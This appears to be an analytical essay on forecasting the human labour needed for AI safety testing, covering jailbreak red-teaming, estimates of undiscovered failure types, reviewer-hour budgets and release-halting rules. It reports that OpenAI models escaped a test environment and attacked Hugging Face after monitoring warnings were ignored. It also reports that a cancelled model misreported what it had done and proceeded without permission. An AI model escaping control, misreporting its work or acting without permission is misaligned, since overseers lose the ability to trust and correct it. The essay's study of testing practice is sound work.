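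Yet the UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 model family in every round. Those experts had privileged access, while FAR.AI's headline figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A low-effort automated test can identify weak models, but a specialist may still need only an afternoon to jailbreak a model that passes.

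### Whether capability predicts effort

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of language models used as testers depends on the gap in capability between the tester and the target. Davies, however, reports that general capability explains little of the difference in resistance between models.

The second result comes from a public competition in which people attacked many models. Capability, measured by a test of hard science questions, accounted for 9.7% of the variation in the models' resistance to attack. Using capability to predict a model's resistance would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with guessing the average for every model.

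The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Panfilov and colleagues tried more than 600 pairings of tester and target, so they could compare stronger and weaker testers against the same target. The competition compared targets whose developers had put very different amounts of work into safeguards, and those differences can easily hide the effect of capability. Panfilov and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale with four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their capability suggested, apparently because of heavy safety training. They left these models out when fitting the trend for targets.

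In Panfilov and colleagues' results, success declines slowly while the tester is at least as capable as the target, then quickly once the target is more capable. If expert human testers are still in the range of slow decline, the target's capability will make little difference to their hours now but could make a large difference later.

An older and much larger study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), supports the same conclusion. Crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's early models to behave badly. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got bigger, but the other kinds of model in the study showed no such trend.

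Investment can abruptly raise a model's resistance to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to new training techniques. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get one request through, up from between two and three. Nobody could have predicted that change from Sol's results without knowing how OpenAI would train Astra.

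Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a human by a fixed score of 89.8% on a broad test of knowledge. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a good red-teamer's skill depends more on experience than on exam results, and red-teamers can use AI themselves. Davies says that the institute's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress.

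A planner would also have to convert the forecast success rates into hours. If a two-hour session succeeds half the time, the average search takes four hours. At a success rate of 5% it takes 40 hours, and at 1% it takes 200. Once success is rare, an error of a few percentage points in the forecast can change the budget severalfold.

### Counting new kinds of failure

A developer can also forecast from the findings of a test already under way. A discovery curve plots the number of types of failure found against the total number of findings. It rises steeply at first, because almost every finding is a new type, and flattens as more findings repeat known types.

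The Good–Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the slope of this curve at the point the testers have reached:

chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all findings

If testers have 200 findings, and 18 types have turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next finding will be a new type is 18/200, or 9%. This is because a finding picked at random from the 200 has a 9% chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have counted as new if it had come last.

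Suppose each finding takes two hours of expert time. If each has a 9% chance of being a new type, the next new type should take about 11 findings, or 22 hours. The 9% estimate is uncertain even when its assumptions hold. If another 10 types have turned up exactly twice, the 95% range for the chance is about 3% to 15%, so the next new type could take 13 to 65 hours on average.

A related formula, which Good and Toulmin published in 1956, predicts how many new types a longer test would find. If f₁ is the number of types seen once, f₂ the number seen twice and so on, and the developer extends the test by a fraction t of its present size, the expected number of new types is

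t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − t⁴ f₄ + …

With 18 types seen once, 10 seen twice, 6 seen three times and 4 seen four times, 100 more findings (t = 0.5) should produce about 7 new types. At two hours per finding, those 100 findings would take 200 hours. For 600 more findings (t = 3), the same four terms give −198 new types, which is impossible. The formula becomes unstable once the extension is longer than the original test, so it can help in deciding whether to double a campaign but not in planning one ten times as large.

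### Why red-teaming breaks the estimate

Both formulas assume that findings are independent draws from a fixed population. Expert red-teaming violates this assumption in several ways.

A tester who has found something that works will often try variations on it, which adds repeats and makes the estimate too low. If the developer pays only for new types, testers will avoid repeats and the estimate will be too high. Either way, the estimate describes what these testers will find next, and real attackers may look elsewhere.

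The model changes during the test, and every repair restarts the count with a smaller sample. OpenAI used the findings on GPT-5.6 to improve its safeguards while outside testers were still working. Suppose 120 of the 200 findings came before a major repair and 80 after it, and 16 types appear exactly once among the later 80. The estimate for the repaired model is then 20%, more than double the figure for the whole campaign.

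Findings also depend on one another. The 200 findings might have come from only 60 separate ideas, with testers filing several variants of each. If 18 of those ideas each exposed a type that no other idea did, the estimate rises from 9% to 30%. Much of OpenAI's outside testing relies on organisations that have worked on several launches and carry their knowledge over. This makes the testing more efficient, but two such teams may share blind spots, and a developer can't treat their hours on one model and their hours on the last as independent measurements.

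The estimate also depends on how the reviewer groups the findings. If broader categories leave only 4 types that appear once, the estimated chance of finding something new drops from 9% to 2% with no further testing.

A very large pilot solves only the problem of sample size. Ganguli and colleagues' 38,961 attempts were far from independent, because they came from 324 people who made about 120 each. If a tenth of the attempts had produced a finding, the Good–Turing estimate would have been based on almost 3,900 findings and had a small statistical error, but it would have applied only to those crowdworkers attacking those models in 2022. It could not have covered failures that depend on later models' abilities, such as carrying out long tasks with software tools.

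To get a usable estimate, a developer could keep one version of the model unchanged for the first two weeks of a campaign and postpone all repairs until those two weeks are over. Testers would log every hour, including hours in which they found nothing, and a reviewer would merge variants of the same idea before counting. The estimate would apply to that version and that team for roughly the next two weeks of similar work. Known failures would stay unfixed in the test version during the delay, but no user is exposed to them before release.

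## What happens to safety planning when the forecast is wrong?

A forecast of human labour can be too low, too high, or accurate about the wrong quantity. In the last case, a developer may get all the labour it planned for and still not find out whether the model is safe.

### Too little labour

Suppose a developer wants experts to check 3,000 pieces of a new model's work. If they find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. The developer expects each check to take 40 minutes and books 2,000 hours over the eight weeks before launch. But the checks turn out to take two hours each, so the job needs 6,000 hours.

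The developer could delay the launch. If the experts keep working at the same pace, they will finish 16 weeks late.

The developer could replace some of the experts with a cheaper substitute, such as a model judge. But if the judge is no better than the tested model, experts would still have to supply at least half of the labels. That would take at least 3,000 hours, which is 1,000 more than the developer has.

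The developer could accept a less strict target. In 2,000 hours the experts can check 1,000 pieces of work, and finding no failures would indicate a failure rate below 0.3%.

Or it could release the model after 1,000 checks and describe it as though it had passed all 3,000. This takes as much testing as lowering the target, but customers would think the limit is three times stricter than the evidence supports. Some of them might have kept the model away from their riskiest work if they had known the weaker limit.

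Commercial pressure probably favours releasing with less testing, because a delay costs sales at once and everyone in the company notices it. Outsiders can't see a missing test, and tracing a failure back to it may take a long time.

### Too much labour

If the developer books 6,000 hours and needs only 2,000, it wastes money and may also waste the time of people who are hard to replace. The surplus 4,000 hours are about two and a half years of one specialist's work. The few people who can judge whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous may also be the people who could design the next test or check the automatic graders.

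A high forecast does more harm if it leads the developer to abandon human review entirely. If a model needs 2,000 hours of review at $150 an hour, the cost is $300,000, but a forecast of 6,000 hours raises the estimate to $900,000. A manager who would have approved the smaller amount might decide that human review is unaffordable and rely on automatic tests. Because the reviews are never done, nobody discovers that the forecast was three times too high. This may be why there seem to be no documented public cases of this error.

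### The right amount of the wrong work

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

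This survey would have counted as complete under a plan that called for a staff survey by February. Surveying more people would have fixed the sample size but not the wording of the questions.

The same thing can happen with tests that have become too easy. According to a commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, with models scoring too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. A developer can run every such test on schedule and learn almost nothing about how much stronger a new model is.

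The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. Reviewers who check only what a filter flags can meet their quota every week without seeing anything it missed.

### What developers commit to

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a great deal about their tests, but neither appears to have published a forecast of how many reviewers or human hours a future model will need. They also don't appear to commit to a minimum number of hours in their safety frameworks or system cards.

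The figures AI companies publish mostly describe finished work, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 cover chip time and weeks of testing, not people's hours. The commentary on Anthropic's August report identifies one human workload, the review of about 50 cases a week. This is a useful measure of current work, but it doesn't show how the workload will change with the next model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how the company reviews models before using them internally and how it monitors their use. The company's commitments concern levels of capability and risk. For example, its policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible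 cause.

Developers have good reason not to promise a fixed number of testing hours. The number would soon be out of date, and a company could meet it with easy work. But without any published plan, outsiders can't tell whether a short test was planned that way or the developer ran out of time.

### Reported cuts in testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the time fell from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

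OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. When asked about the story later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

This is fairly strong evidence that testers had less time. It is weaker evidence that the tests got worse, because automation can shorten a test without weakening it, at least for failures that the developer already knows how to score. It is not evidence of a forecasting error, because nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI estimated the labour and got it wrong. OpenAI may have chosen to spend less time on testing.

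A later case links a deadline more directly to a safety problem. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models well enough during tests, according to the summary in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say no extra controls followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

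OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously but recognises that it has to improve faster. He said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it does research and testing.

There is evidence that safety work suffered here. People inside the company identified a weakness, but the schedule took priority. We don't know whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the attacks, or whether anyone had forecast how much monitoring the tests would need.

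### Research that sped up more than the public report suggested

Errors about the pace of AI progress are better documented. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

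METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

By October 2026, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The public can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

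Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

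METR's findings show that the public report understated the speed-up, but not that Anthropic cut any safety work because of it. Still, a review team that expected a year to prepare for a given improvement in its models will have only six months if progress is twice as fast as forecast.

Several forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's result very unexpected and now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying much the same in public.

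### How far off forecasts of AI progress have been

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, while company leaders expected slightly too much progress.

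The forecast of how long a task AI can complete matters directly for review time. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it passed that level in April. Todd's prediction of six hours seems on track, but his forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, was far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 it was already 94%.

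Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Not every forecast was too slow. Todd correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and his forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Epoch AI scored a separate survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the medians were mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The result on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points higher than forecast. Forecasts for the same benchmark can therefore be nearly right one year and badly wrong the next.

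None of these forecasts concerned human labour. They show that planners may underestimate what the next model can do, but converting that underestimate into hours of review takes a further step.

### A one-year plan with the wrong doubling time

Suppose review time grows in proportion to the length of the tasks a model completes. A developer's reviewers check 500 pieces of work a month, and each piece takes an hour to review at the start of the year. The planner assumes that task lengths double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, but they double every 3.6 months, the current figure from Kinniment and colleagues.

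After a year, the load per piece of work has grown by

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 in the plan, and 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 in reality

| | Plan | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per review after 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Hours per review after 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Hours per review after 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Total hours for the year | 11,500 | 23,600 |

If the reviewers keep checking everything, they use up the year's budget late in the ninth month. If they stick to the monthly budget and still check all 500 pieces, by December they can spend only about a third of the time each one needs.

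A compromise like Todd's would not have helped much. A doubling time of 5.3 months, halfway between the two, gives 4.8 hours per review at the end of the year, less than half the true figure.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. If the doubling time is off by 10%, the most it varied in ErnestScribbler's checks, one-year growth could be anywhere from 8 to 13 times. If review time grows only with the square root of task length, the plan expects it to grow 1.8 times, but it actually grows 3.2 times.

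A developer could also make the opposite mistake and plan for tenfold growth that its own reviewers never see. Naam reports that the length of the tasks that models complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

### Adding a margin

Planners can protect against these errors by buying more labour than the forecast calls for. The newsvendor rule can set this margin based on the costs of a shortage and a surplus, but only if the forecaster's range of possible requirements is realistic. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow.

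Growth also uses up a margin quickly. In the one-year plan, a 50% margin would add about 5,800 reviewer hours but delay the shortage by less than two months, to the eleventh month. To last the full year, the developer would have needed a margin of about 105%, which a manager looking at the seven-month trend would probably have refused.

A planner can answer the first objection by setting the margin based on how wrong earlier forecasts were, not on how confident the forecaster feels. The second is harder to answer, but a developer could maintain a margin by paying specialists a reduced fee to stay available and releasing them if the work doesn't arrive. This would also limit the damage if the forecast is too high.

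### Reviewing the budget during the year

A developer could instead approve the budget one quarter at a time and make a new forecast at each review. This relies less on the original trend, but the early signs are easy to misread. After three months, the reviewers in the example have used about 2,030 hours, compared with 1,750 in the plan. An overrun of 16% could just mean a busy quarter. The time per review is a better warning, because it has risen by 78% instead of the expected 35%. If it continues to grow at that rate, the remaining nine months will need about 21,500 hours, and the plan has only 9,800 left.

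Even a developer who sees this in March may not be able to act quickly, because vendors need notice and qualified specialists may be working for someone else. A review held just before a launch also gives managers a chance to relax the target, and the exchange at OpenAI suggests how that discussion might go.

To prevent this, the developer can fix the safety target at the start and let only the budget and launch date change. It can also release the model gradually. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) describes a government request that OpenAI open access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time. The reason was security, but a gradual release would also let a developer measure the review load on real work while there are few users. But very rare failures may not appear until the model has far more users.

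### Halting a release until the evidence exists

Under a halting rule, the developer states in advance what evidence it needs and doesn't release the model without it. If the developer forecast too little work, it has to delay the launch rather than test less or quietly lower the target.

A company can stop a launch at a late stage, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, it was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it wasn't reliable enough to release. Because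 the problems were in the model's behaviour, completing more hours of testing would not have made it ready for release.

The commercial objection to waiting is that a company may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes accept that risk, but it is only one case, and the company might not do the same repeatedly or when a rival was about to launch. A law that applied the same rule to every developer would weaken the objection, at least among the companies it covered.

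The evidence may also be inconclusive. METR's range of 1.3 to three times includes Anthropic's threshold of two. A rule that takes effect when the best estimate passes two would depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2. A rule that takes effect unless the developer can rule out a factor of two would already have applied. This stricter rule is better suited to safety, because a developer who hasn't done enough tests will have a wide range and so can't proceed, though it will also stop some safe models.

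Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks but acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If outsiders can't check a halting rule, they have to rely on the company to apply it to itself.

Even so, of these remedies, only a halting rule still protects users when the forecast is too low by a factor of three. A developer should combine it with a margin and regular reviews, because a developer that runs short of reviewers before every launch will soon want to weaken the rule.
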